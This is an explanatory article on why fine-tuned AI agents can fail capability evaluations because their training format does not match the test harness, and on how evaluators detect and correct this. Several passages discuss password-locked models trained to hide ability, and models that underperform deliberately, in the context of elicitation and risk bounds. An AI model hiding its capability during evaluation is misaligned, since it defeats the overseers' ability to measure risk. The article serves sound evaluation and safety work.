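If the test scaffold has different tools, the raw outputs will fail at the first call when replayed, which shows there is a mismatch. The evaluator can then translate the actions into the scaffold's tool calls and replay them. If the translated runs succeed, the test harness has everything those solutions need and the scorer accepts them, so a model's failure on these tasks can't be due to a missing tool or a broken environment.

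The replay program never reads its input, so even a harness that sent an empty prompt would pass. Replay therefore tests the parser, tool schema, tools, stopping rule and scorer, but not how the template or observations affect the model.

### Measure the loss under both renderings

The third check measures whether the differences in the prompt affect the model. The replay has already produced the harness's prompt at every step, so the evaluator can save these and calculate how probable the fine-tuned model finds the recorded outputs after each kind of prompt. With the earlier notation, and $N$ for the total number of tokens in the outputs $y_i$, the gap per token is

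$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[\log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid R_{\text{train}}(h_i)\big) - \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid R_{\text{test}}(h_i)\big)\Big]$$

The demonstrations have to be ones the model did not train on, because it may have memorised its training demonstrations along with their format. A positive $\Delta$ means the correct outputs are less probable in the harness than in the training format.

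A small average gap can make a call much less likely. At 0.05 per token, the gap adds up to 2 over a 40-token call, which lowers the probability of that exact call to $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of its previous value. The gap may also be concentrated in a few tokens, so it helps to calculate it separately for different parts of the output. A gap at the opening of a call suggests a problem with syntax, while a gap in the arguments alone suggests that the model is misreading the observations. If the end-of-turn marker has become less probable, the template is the first thing to inspect.

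Some prompts are harder for any model, so the evaluator should also calculate the gap $\Delta$ for the starting model. The fine-tuned model passes if its gap is no larger than the starting model's, allowing for variation between demonstrations. There is no established threshold.

The calculation needs a correction if the test requires a different tool-call syntax from the one in the recorded outputs. A model that follows the harness's instructions to write JSON *should* assign the recorded XML a low probability. For the second term, the evaluator therefore has to translate the outputs into the test syntax, and then compare log-probability per output because translation changes the number of tokens.

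Passing this check doesn't guarantee good runs, because the check starts every step from a correct history, while a real agent also has to continue from its own mistakes. The check also doesn't involve the parser, so the replay is still needed.

### Run a pilot and read the logs

The next checks require running the model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarizes the checklist that researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) use. It calls for an appropriate baseline, a pilot study, and finding and fixing egregious failures. It also calls for dealing properly with differences between training and test data, though it doesn't prescribe a particular test for tool-call formats.

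A larger pilot is more likely to find rare faults. A pilot of 20 runs has an 88% chance of showing a fault that affects 10% of runs, but only a 64% chance of showing one that affects 5%. A few runs are enough to find a very common fault. Most of SWE-Lego's runs in OpenCode had no readable action, so a pilot of ten runs would have had a greater than 99.9% chance of including at least one of these.

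| Count | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted calls per run | Far fewer than in the demonstrations | Missing assistant-start marker, or calls that the parser doesn't find |
| Valid-call rate | Lower than for a model known to work | Wrong syntax or unfamiliar tool schema |
| Turns without a call | Call markup left in the text | Wrong parser |
| Outputs that hit a length limit | Outputs that end inside a call | Server limit |
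| Runs that hit a step or time limit | Repeated calls, or a finished repair with no submission | Deleted history, or a different way of ending |

The required valid-call rate depends on run length. If a single invalid call ends a run, about 99.8% of calls must be valid for 90% of 63-turn runs to avoid one. At that rate, a pilot of 20 such runs would contain about two invalid calls. A scaffold that allows retries can tolerate more invalid calls if the model recovers from its errors.

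Stop reasons also need to be compared with those from a reference deployment. In the Kimi K2 test, Moonshot's API ended 1,286 responses with a tool call, 2,679 with an ordinary stop and 35 in some other way. For the faulty vLLM set-up, the counts were 248, 3,705 and 44. Almost every vLLM response still ended with a tool call or an ordinary stop, so the fault was visible only in the comparison. Even after the repairs, 18% of vLLM's tool-calling responses came on requests where Moonshot's API had made no call, and vLLM made no call on 15% of the requests where Moonshot's API had made one.

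Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation framework, can stop an evaluation when the share of runs with errors exceeds a limit. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* gives 10% as an example. But a run may finish without raising an error even if the parser reads none of the model's tool calls, so this limit can't be relied on to catch a silent parser failure.

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking exercises. The scaffold's instructions required a tool call in every turn, so close to 100% of model messages should have contained one. For three models the share was below 75%, and UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports two agents below 50%. Whenever a message had no call, the scaffold inserted a message asking the model to continue, which used up tokens and filled the context.

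The researchers also checked the log of parsing errors and found a negligible number. This is weak evidence by itself, because a parser that misses a call without raising an error logs nothing. The runs themselves were better evidence, because they showed that several models had stopped working on the task and were writing summaries or asking the user for help. The researchers thought different prompts might raise the call rates.

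The researchers' scaffold sent earlier messages back to the model without its reasoning. MiniMax's figures show that this can lower some models' scores considerably. The review doesn't measure whether it did so here, but it found that two models used few reasoning tokens even though the researchers had set reasoning to "high". Counting reasoning tokens in a pilot shows whether the setting has the intended effect.

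A pilot run can also expose a time limit that is too short for the test's call format. Bob (2026), in *The One Config Option*, reports that seven of eight coding scenarios timed out without an error when the agent used its model's native tool calls. Six of the eight passed after the agent switched to shell blocks, which let the model send several commands in one response. Bob attributes the timeouts to the delay of making a separate request for each command. Eight scenarios from a personal blog are little evidence of how common the problem is, but counting timeouts would have revealed it at once.

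The evaluator then has to read some of the runs. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend sampling successes as well as failures, and suggest looking at runs with tool errors, runs close to a limit, and cases where the agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. The last group is especially useful for finding a mismatch, since a model that merely lacks skill should do better on easy tasks. Dubois and colleagues advise dealing with faults in the environment before drawing conclusions about the agent.

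Software can help with larger numbers of runs. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduces an open-source tool for searching transcripts, and evaluators can write their own automated scanners for it. Docent, a similar tool, uses language models to flag parts of a run that match a written rubric. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether a tool call is valid JSON, but a person or another model has to judge whether an agent misunderstood a file.

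Automated judgements need checking too. In one example from Dubois and colleagues, a keyword search missed refusals because models worded them differently. They advise evaluators to label a sample of runs by hand, including some the scanner did not flag, and measure how often the scanner's results match the labels.

### Decide which failures to repair

Some of the failures in the logs will have an easy fix. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, divides failures into three kinds:

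- *Spurious* failures have a simple fix that works across nearly all tasks, and do not reflect the model's underlying capability. METR's examples include failure to follow simple formatting, a prompt that describes the tool syntax incorrectly, and truncated task instructions.
- *Real* failures have no obvious fix. Examples are faulty reasoning about a technical concept and difficulty using information from earlier in the context.
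- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on some tasks but may do harm on others. An example is a scaffold that shortens the history and thereby loses important information.

METR tells evaluators to remove spurious failures even when they first appear in the final test. Evaluators can fix the cause and run the task again, patch the run and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. They should try to fix real failures on a separate set of development tasks, but should not correct any that remain in the final test. They can treat tradeoffs either way.

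A wrong parser or template clearly belongs in the first group, but other mismatches are harder to place. For example, a model fine-tuned on short runs may lose track of earlier information after 80,000 tokens. METR lists this kind of failure as real, but longer demonstrations might have prevented it. Evaluators who sort failures only by their appearance could therefore mistake a mismatch for a limit of the model.

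Under METR's criteria, a spurious failure of behaviour should be recognisable to an attentive person without special knowledge, and it should recur in the same direction. An agent that copies line numbers into every edit meets both conditions. An agent that makes a different mistake each time probably doesn't, but a mismatch could still have contributed to its mistakes.

In its guidelines, METR also asks evaluators to read every final run that fell short of the best possible score and explain why. For SWE-Lego in OpenCode, that would mean 458 runs. Evaluators must then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR presents all of this as "reasoned guesses" that it had not tested in a full evaluation. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* adds that the method can underestimate a model if evaluators overlook or misclassify fixable failures, and overestimate it if they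 treat real failures as spurious.

Later guidance hasn't settled the details for agents. In its July 2026 best-practice document, the international network of AI institutes leaves scaffold design and sandbox configuration to other publications, including METR's protocol (NAAIMES, 2026).

### Test both models in both scaffolds

The pilot can show that runs fail, but not how much fine-tuning contributed. To measure that, the evaluator runs the starting model and the fine-tuned model in both the training scaffold and the test scaffold, on the same tasks and with the same limits. Kim and colleagues used this comparison for research. The evaluation guidance is less demanding. METR requires a trial of the whole procedure on a reference model, to check whether the model's score is as expected.

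A reference model with a good published score in the test scaffold is a useful fifth cell, because a low score from it would suggest a fault in the installation.

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning helps in the training scaffold but much less, or not at all, in the test scaffold | Format mismatch |
| Fine-tuning helps in neither | Inadequate training or lack of capability |
| Both models do badly in the test scaffold, but the reference model does well | The test scaffold suits the starting model badly, perhaps because of its earlier training |
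| The reference model also does badly in the test scaffold | Faulty harness |

SWE-Lego's scores on SWE-bench Verified give a complete example, with OpenHands as the training scaffold and OpenCode as the test scaffold.

| Model | OpenHands (%) | OpenCode (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, starting model | 29.0 | 18.4 | −10.6 |
| SWE-Lego, fine-tuned | 52.6 | 8.4 | −44.2 |
| Gain from fine-tuning (points) | 23.6 | −10.0 | −33.6 |

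The fine-tuned model lost 33.6 points more than its starting model did. To see how much of this could be chance, treat each score as a proportion $p_k$ of 500 independent tasks. The standard error of the difference combines the errors of all four scores:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{500}} \approx 3.7 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 26 to 41 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The true interval is probably narrower, because all four scores come from the same tasks and a task that is hard in one cell tends to be hard in the others. The evaluator could calculate it directly from the results for individual tasks.

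The 10.0-point drop below the starting model in OpenCode is also too large to be due to chance, with an interval from about 6 to 14 points.

The interval doesn't cover differences in test setup between researchers, and the 52.6 is a published score that Thangarajah and colleagues did not measure themselves. Tao and colleagues report a lower figure for Qwen3-32B in OpenHands, 23.2. Using it would raise the loss from 33.6 to 39.4 points, so this uncertainty doesn't weaken the conclusion.

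A model with a higher starting score can also lose more points. Qwen3-32B kept 63% of its OpenHands score in OpenCode. If SWE-Lego had kept the same share, it would have scored 33.4, but it scored 25 points lower, so the mismatch remains after accounting for the difference in starting scores.

In the fifth cell, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B scored 46.0 in the same OpenCode set-up, so the harness isn't generally broken. You can't tell from the other four cells which part of the interface is responsible. In this case, the logs showed that OpenCode's parser couldn't read SWE-Lego's calls.

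Testing all five cells on 500 tasks takes 2,500 runs. With 100 tasks per cell, the margin of error for these scores grows from 7 points to 16, and with 50 tasks to 23. With 50 tasks, SWE-Lego's loss would still stand out, but the Nebius model's 18-point loss in mini-swe-agent would not. A small version of this check can therefore confirm a severe mismatch but can't rule out a moderate one.

The subtraction is also uninformative when the starting model scores near zero in both scaffolds, because its score can't fall enough to show whether the test scaffold is harder. The reference model is more important in that case, though different things may be difficult for it.

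### When the calls are valid but success is lost

SWE-Lego's mismatch was easy to locate because the calls were unreadable. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a case with a much less visible cause. They tested agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, whose 39 tasks require running the code of published scientific papers and answering questions about the results.

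| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Developer's own scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 94.9 (Codex CLI) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 92.3 (Claude Code) |

GPT-5.4 solved 20 tasks in the CORE-Agent scaffold and 37 in Codex CLI. The 95% intervals for its solve rate, 36 to 66% and 83 to 99%, do not overlap. Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold provides what the tasks require. GPT-5.4 can also solve most of the tasks, as its Codex CLI result shows, so the 17-task gap comes from something about how it works with CORE-Agent.

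Nadgir and colleagues used Docent to look for solutions that the scorer had wrongly rejected, and read every run with an incorrect result themselves. CORE-Agent had 26 failures across three models. They attributed 14 to a wrong metric or computation, 5 to problems with images or web access, 3 to timeouts, 2 to giving up, 2 to rounding, and none to a format mismatch.

The scores imply that 19 of the 26 failures were GPT-5.4's and 7 were an older Claude model's, so at least 7 of the 14 wrong computations must have been GPT-5.4's. An agent has to run code and read the output to compute the wrong quantity, so GPT-5.4's tool calls were evidently working.

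An evaluator with only the CORE-Agent logs would see valid calls followed by poor analysis, which METR's scheme would probably class as real failures. The result in Codex CLI shows that this classification would greatly underestimate the model's ability. The result doesn't show that a mismatch with GPT-5.4's training caused the difference, because there is no starting model to compare and Codex CLI may give this model more help in other ways.

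To look for this kind of loss more directly in a fine-tuned model, the evaluator can take the history at a fixed point in a run, render it in both formats, sample several next actions from each, and have someone who can't see the format judge whether they are right. This estimates $g$, the chance that a valid call is a right action, under each format. A clear difference in $g$ would indicate a mismatch even if $v$ were 100% in both. This test is also an inference from the mechanisms, and judging the actions would take some expertise.

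Valid calls can also hide a failure unrelated to format. One model in UK AISI's review, B4, called a tool in almost every turn, but in about 30% of its attempts it never engaged with the task. In those attempts, 95% of its messages were refusals, mostly submitted through the answer tool. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its valid-call rate would have looked excellent. The researchers first noticed the refusals while reading a sample of failed transcripts, and an analysis of transcript lengths then showed how common they were. METR counts refusals as spurious failures, so these attempts should not count as evidence that B4 couldn't solve the exercises.

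### Repair the mismatch and test again

The most convincing evidence that a mismatch lowered a score is that the score rises when the mismatch is fixed. The evaluator can fix it by adapting either the harness or the model.

Adapting the harness takes less work. For SWE-Lego in OpenCode, it would mean writing a parser for the model's syntax. Before running the model again, the evaluator could apply this parser to saved outputs from the failed runs and count how many calls it recovers. Only the first call of each run is a fair test, because the later outputs came after error messages. If the parser reads most of the first calls, a new set of runs is worthwhile.

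A very lenient parser can repair mistakes that should count against the model. Reporting the valid-call rate under both the strict and the lenient parser shows how much of the improvement depends on lenient parsing.

If the mismatch is in the observations or the order of work, the evaluator may have to convert the demonstrations to the test format or record new ones, then retrain. A short retraining can confirm a mismatch but can't rule one out, since it closed only part of the gap in the ALFWorld experiments.

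Either kind of repair might also help a model that has no mismatch, so the starting model needs to be tested with the same new parser, prompt or scaffold. If a new prompt raises both models' scores by 15 points, it has improved the harness in general. If it raises only the fine-tuned model's score, and brings it close to that model's score in the training scaffold, a mismatch is the most likely explanation. When the repair involves retraining, it is fairer to compare the retrained model with one given the same amount of extra training in the old format.

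Repeatedly repairing the set-up risks fitting it to the test. METR therefore has evaluators make their changes on the development tasks, and treats it as a warning sign if the model scores much higher there than on the final test. It also asks them to report the best-performing combination of model version and scaffold. For SWE-Lego, that would be the score of 52.6 in OpenHands rather than the 8.4 in OpenCode, if the purpose is to measure what someone could achieve with the model.

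Evaluators can also test the procedure. METR suggests an optional trial on a *password-locked* model, one trained to hide its ability unless the prompt contains a password. A sound evaluation should reach the same score with or without the lock. To test the format checks in a similar way, evaluators could take a model that works well in the harness, fine-tune a copy on demonstrations in a different syntax, and run the checks on the copy. If the checks miss this known mismatch, a clean result on the real model is little evidence that its training format matches the harness.

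## What a failed fine-tuning run shows about a model's capability

Suppose an evaluator has run these checks and repaired the faults they exposed, but the fine-tuned model still fails most of its tasks. Concluding that the model cannot act as an agent takes four steps, each with its own assumption:

1. The model failed in this harness, so it can't do the tasks. This assumes that neither a format mismatch nor a broken harness caused the failure.
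2. The fine-tuned model can't do the tasks, so fine-tuning can't teach the starting model to do them. This assumes that the training was adequate.
3. This team couldn't get the model to do the tasks, so nobody with similar resources could. This assumes that the team was at least as skilled and persistent as anyone else would be.
4. Nobody could get the model to do these tasks, so it can't act as an agent. This assumes that the tasks represent agentic work in general.

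The last assumption rarely holds. A model that can't repair a large codebase may still be good at searching the web, so the conclusion should be limited to the kind of task tested. The assumption about training can also fail, even when the harness matches the training data. For example, Wang and colleagues' online-shop agent did far worse after imitating filtered runs than a specialist trained from the same starting model.

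### An illustrative calculation

A made-up example shows how much a possible mismatch weakens the evidence. Call a model capable if good fine-tuning would enable it to do the tasks, and suppose that the evaluator initially thinks it equally likely to be capable or incapable. An incapable model fails the test 98% of the time. A capable one fails 20% of the time if the formats match, because the training may have gone badly, and 95% of the time if they don't. If $m$ is the chance of a mismatch, the probability that a model is incapable, given that it failed, is

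$$\Pr(\text{incapable} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.20\,(1-m) + 0.95\,m}$$

The even starting odds cancel out. The table shows what the evaluator should believe after a failure, with rounded figures.

| Chance of mismatch before the test | Incapable | Capable, formats match | Capable, formats don't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 3% | 81% | 16% | 2% |
| 0% | 83% | 17% | 0% |

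Cutting the chance of a mismatch from 30% to 3% raises the evaluator's belief that the model is incapable from 70% to 81%. Eliminating the remaining 3% would add only 2 points, because inadequate training is then the main alternative explanation for the failure. If training were poor enough that a capable model with matching formats failed half the time instead of 20% of the time, the evaluator's belief would be only 66%, even with a 3% chance of a mismatch.

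The evaluator's initial confidence also matters. An evaluator who was 80% confident that the model was capable, perhaps because it had done well on similar tasks, should be only 37% confident that it is incapable after a failed run with a 30% chance of mismatch, or 52% confident if the chance was 3%.

In this example, a success would be much stronger evidence than a failure. Starting from even odds, the evaluator could be about 97% confident that a successful model is capable, whether the chance of a mismatch was 3% or 30%. In practice, these probabilities are hard to estimate, and it is unclear how much the checks in the previous section reduce $m$.

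### A matching format can still be a poor one

In *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities*, Chapman (2024) found that the choice of format can limit a model's performance even when training and testing use the same format. Chapman fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to choose chess moves in several formats and tested each model in the format it was trained on. In one group of formats, a single user message contained the whole game so far, as in `1. e4 e5 2. Nc3`. In the other, each move was a separate message, with the two players' moves alternating between the user and assistant roles. Both present the same information, and a few lines of code could convert one into the other.

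The test games came from about 6,000 games between people, 500 between versions of the chess program Stockfish, and 300 played by GPT-3.5 models. At a random point in each game, the model had to choose the next move. Chapman mainly counted illegal moves, but also measured how much worse each legal move was than Stockfish's choice. Before fine-tuning, about 5% to just over 25% of the model's moves were illegal, depending on the prompt.

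Fine-tuning mostly removed the differences between whole-game prompts with different instructions. The models trained on separate messages still made more illegal moves. Their legal moves also tended to be worse, though this difference was less clear. To compare move quality fairly, Chapman had to leave out every position where any of the compared models made an illegal move, including many of the harder positions.

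The moves also suggest that the two groups had learned different things. The models trained on whole games often chose the same moves as one another. The models trained on separate messages agreed with them less often than GPT-3.5 did when given whole-game prompts before any fine-tuning.

The separate-message set-up used the same format in training and testing, so comparing tokens, replaying demonstrations and measuring the loss would find nothing wrong with it. An evaluator who tried only this format would rule out a mismatch and still underestimate how well GPT-3.5 can play. Even the whole-game format may not have been the best. A related OpenAI model that continues plain text, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, made illegal moves at most 0.25% of the time without fine-tuning, and none of the fine-tuned chat models matched it.

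Pretraining is a plausible cause. GPT-3.5's pretraining data probably included many games in whole-game notation, and fine-tuning on separate messages may not have given the model access to what it had learned from them. GPT-4's pretraining data included games in such a notation, according to an OpenAI paper quoted by Willison (2024), but this is only indirect evidence about GPT-3.5.

Chapman originally called the post "Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation". A commenter who had worked on password-locked models objected that this overstated the results, because more fine-tuning might have closed the gap and the effect might be specific to GPT-3.5 and chess. The commenter also asked how many examples Chapman had used, whether there had been several runs with different random seeds, and whether OpenAI's fine-tuning service updated too few weights. Another commenter thought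 the result had little to do with format and more to do with how hard it is to fine-tune language models properly. The post now has the narrower title that the first commenter suggested.

The objection to the original title is fair, since one old model playing one game can't support a general claim about fine-tuning. But even if more data would have closed the gap, the format still determined how much was needed. An evaluator with a fixed budget could fail in one format and succeed in the other.

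Later chess experiments that Willison describes are consistent with this, though they don't replicate Chapman's comparison. Giving the model three examples of inputs with the expected answers greatly improved its play. Having it repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one also helped. This repetition puts the whole game in one block directly before the answer. These experiments included some fine-tuning, but Willison found the prompting results more convincing.

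An evaluator can reduce this risk by comparing two or three formats in small fine-tuning runs before collecting all the demonstrations. One format should be close to the one the model's developer uses, or to text that was probably common in the model's pretraining data.

### When elicitation bounds what others could do

Another team could get more from the same model by, for example, finding a better format. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research explains when an evaluator can rule this out. It calls elicitation *human-bounding* if it gives an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. The evaluator's team stands in for the adversary, so the result is an upper limit only if the team is at least as capable. For example, a hundred full-time contractors would probably outmatch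 all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model.

This comparison of labour and skill is fairly simple if methods stay the same, but they usually improve. Redwood Research doubts that any team could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods improve, and respond if the score rises. Once it has released the weights, it can still repeat the evaluation, but it can't take back the copies people have downloaded. A failed run on an open-weight model therefore shows what current methods can achieve, and any claim about what the model could do next year also requires a forecast of how methods will improve.

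Elicitation can also be *generalization-bounding*, meaning it sets a limit on how dangerous the model's own behaviour could become on new inputs in deployment. Fine-tuning sets such a limit only if whatever makes the model underperform in the test also occurs in training, the training signal penalises it, and training then removes it. Redwood Research applies these conditions mainly to models that underperform deliberately, but they also help explain failures caused by format.

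With a syntax mismatch, the calls in the demonstrations are correct for the scaffold that recorded them, so the error appears only in the test and training can't penalise it. In the chess study, illegal moves could also occur in training. Chapman trained the models on the best of several sampled moves, which should have discouraged illegal ones, but the models trained on separate messages still made too many.

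Redwood Research also expects "more boring failures", such as too few demonstrations, or demonstrations of a strategy that doesn't suit the model. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts. Training them to imitate the experts could therefore make them check less often and do worse.

An evaluation that misses some of a model's ability can still be useful if there is a safety margin between the measured score and a dangerous level. But the margin may have to be very large. A 20-point margin would not have covered SWE-Lego's 44-point drop in OpenCode.

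### Measuring a model or a system

The number of scaffolds an evaluator needs depends on whether the score should describe the model alone or the model together with one scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same data can be reliable for one purpose and unreliable for the other. The paper analyses 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks and uses nine of them to estimate how reliably each benchmark ranks models and model-scaffold systems. A reliability of 1 means the ranking reflects only lasting differences between the models or systems, and 0 means it reflects none.

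For systems, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. For models, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. The formula for models shows why adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ to some models doing better on particular tasks, and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ to some models doing better in particular scaffolds. The remaining variance is $\sigma_e^2$, and $n_i$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. More tasks reduce every error term except $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$, which only more scaffolds can reduce. A format mismatch belongs in this term because it lowers one model's score in one scaffold. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability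 of any benchmark's model ranking by less than 0.1.

Hardy and colleagues therefore recommend testing in several scaffolds if the purpose is to evaluate the model. If the purpose is to evaluate a complete system, they treat the scaffold's effects as part of what the score should measure. A company that will sell a fine-tuned model only inside its own coding tool needs to know how well the model works in that tool. If the tool's schema confuses the model, customers will have the same problem even if the model scores better elsewhere. The company might, however, learn from a better score elsewhere that changing the schema is worthwhile.

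To assess the risk of released weights, an evaluator has to test the model in several scaffolds and report the best result, as METR's guidelines also recommend. Testing only one scaffold is too narrow because anyone who downloads the model can choose another. An average over scaffolds would understate the risk, since a person who wants to misuse the model will look for the scaffold that works best.

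The estimates are rough because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. For example, the agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web's model ranking was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. These figures are also for rankings, and Hardy and colleagues found that the scores themselves were substantially less reliable, which matters for a risk assessment that compares a score with a fixed threshold.

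A model's capability may not be fully separable from its scaffold. On CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode. But the outcome differed on 12 tasks, and the model failed only one task in both. If the failures in the two scaffolds were unrelated, outcomes would differ on about 11 or 12 tasks, so the model was no more likely than usual to fail a task in one scaffold if it had failed it in the other. Some of the difference could be due to chance or to reasoning being on in OpenCode and off in CORE-Agent.

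Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task at least once in some scaffold. Choosing the best scaffold for each task afterwards would give both models 100%, although this also selects for lucky runs. The results still show that GPT-5.4 could solve the 19 tasks it failed in CORE-Agent.

The scaffolds changed how the models worked. GPT-5.4 read results from images of figures in 1% of its runs in Codex CLI and 56% in CORE-Agent. Agents that repaired a paper's original code succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for agents that rewrote it. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, which suggests that it isn't just a result of agents rewriting code more often on hard tasks. Agents repaired the code 82% of the time in Codex CLI and 49% of the time in CORE-Agent. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that scaffolds limit the ways an agent can solve a task, while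 models determine how well the agent uses them.

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) presents a method that improves scaffolds automatically, but leaves out the action and observation format as "non-essential to practical performance". This may be reasonable for a general model that can follow many formats, but not for one like SWE-Lego. The paper does agree that failures often come from doing things in the wrong order rather than from a lack of capability. In one of its examples, agents on SWE-bench commit their changes before submitting, which leaves the scorer with an empty patch.

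### When the matched score is too high

Matching the harness to the training data can also lead an evaluator to overestimate the model's performance in other harnesses. The model that Thangarajah and colleagues trained on Claude Code runs kept little of its gain in OpenCode. Its Claude Code score is the relevant one for estimating what a determined user could achieve, since that user can also run Claude Code, but it is too high as a prediction of the model's performance in another company's product.

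Nadgir and colleagues warn that developers who keep changing prompts, time limits and error handling after seeing benchmark failures may also fit the agent to that benchmark. To test for this, they made 19 new tasks, mostly from fields that CORE-Bench doesn't cover. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort scored 89.5% on these in Codex CLI, compared with 94.9% on the original tasks, and GPT-5.2 rose from 94.9% to 100%. One new task is worth about 5 points, so there is no sign of a large drop in scores.

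The agents used Codex CLI for both sets, so the result shows that their performance carries over to new tasks, but doesn't show whether it carries over to new scaffolds. An evaluator who claims that a fine-tuned model is generally competent should also test it in a scaffold that wasn't used to record its demonstrations or adjust its prompts.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues had to make this kind of inference in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), before OpenAI released gpt-oss. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

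The cybersecurity version of gpt-oss is the closest to the coding agents discussed so far. Researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on 264 hacking exercises, using a terminal and a web browser, then tested it on professional-level exercises held out of the training set and on five simulated computer networks. Its score on the professional exercises rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and stayed below that of OpenAI's o3 model. On the networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it had hints, so the tests without hints couldn't show whether fine-tuning had improved gpt-oss.

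A format mismatch is less likely here than in most of the earlier examples. The model was trained and tested with the same kinds of tools and at the highest reasoning setting, and OpenAI had designed gpt-oss's conversation format. But the main text doesn't describe a direct comparison of the training and test prompts or give a valid-call rate.

That rate would have helped to interpret one of the failures. Wallace and colleagues list "parsing issues" among the model's problems, along with poor time management and giving up too soon, and attribute most failures to weak general agentic capability. That explanation could be right if the model misread its tools' output, but if the harness failed to parse the model's calls, the failure would be spurious in METR's terms. Without more detail, a reader can't tell which happened or how often.

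They also trained gpt-oss to imitate successful runs by a precursor of o3. In one version, gpt-oss first reworded every message to make the demonstrations more like its own output. Neither version improved the score. This is some evidence that unfamiliar wording was not the main obstacle, but rewording the messages wouldn't necessarily change the order of actions or the strategy behind them. Taking the best of several attempts, or having the model choose among several possible tool calls at each step, added at most four points.

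None of this shows that gpt-oss was unable to act as an agent. It had extensive agentic training before the experiment, and the researchers say this is why further training helped so little. They concluded only that the fine-tuned versions generally performed below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. They say they may have underestimated the model because their datasets were small and their scaffolds simple.

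Wallace and colleagues also compared the biology version of gpt-oss with other companies' open-weight models, which they did not fine-tune. This favoured gpt-oss and probably made its release look riskier than it was. That error is safer for a release decision than understating what gpt-oss could do, but it makes the comparison a poor way to rank the underlying models.

### What an evaluator should disclose

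A report of a failed run should let readers check each step from the score to the conclusion.

| What to disclose | What readers can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Whether the claim is about the model or one system, and whose efforts the team stands in for | Whether one scaffold and this budget are enough |
| The scaffold, template and lengths of the demonstrations, and which runs were left out | How the training data differ from the test |
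| One full prompt from training and one from the test, with the tool schema, parser and software versions | Whether the formats match |
| Valid-call rates, stop reasons, and how many runs hit a limit | Whether the harness prevented the model from acting |
| The training method, amount of data, settings tried and number of random seeds | Whether the training was adequate |
| Every format and scaffold tried, including the unsuccessful ones | Whether the chosen format was a good one |
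| Scores of the starting model and a reference model on the same tasks, with their uncertainty | What fine-tuning changed, and whether the harness works |
| How many failed runs the evaluator read, their causes, and any known faults that remain | How much a repair might raise the score |

The conclusion drawn from a failed fine-tuning run should be no broader than the evidence. An evaluator might write that a model fine-tuned on 600 runs resolved 12% of 500 repair tasks in the matching scaffold, compared with 10% before fine-tuning. The evaluator might add that 99% of the fine-tuned model's calls were valid and that two other formats did no better. This is more useful to a reader than the statement that the model can't act as an agent.

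Some of these details may be too sensitive to publish. Wallace and colleagues describe their training only in general terms, to avoid helping anyone repeat it for harmful purposes. In such cases, outside reviewers can examine the details in private. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang received an early draft, along with unpublished information about the training data, methods and scaffolds. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent, and tested stronger scaffolds as a result. The model card also summarises the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI did not follow, so readers can see which of the main concerns remain.
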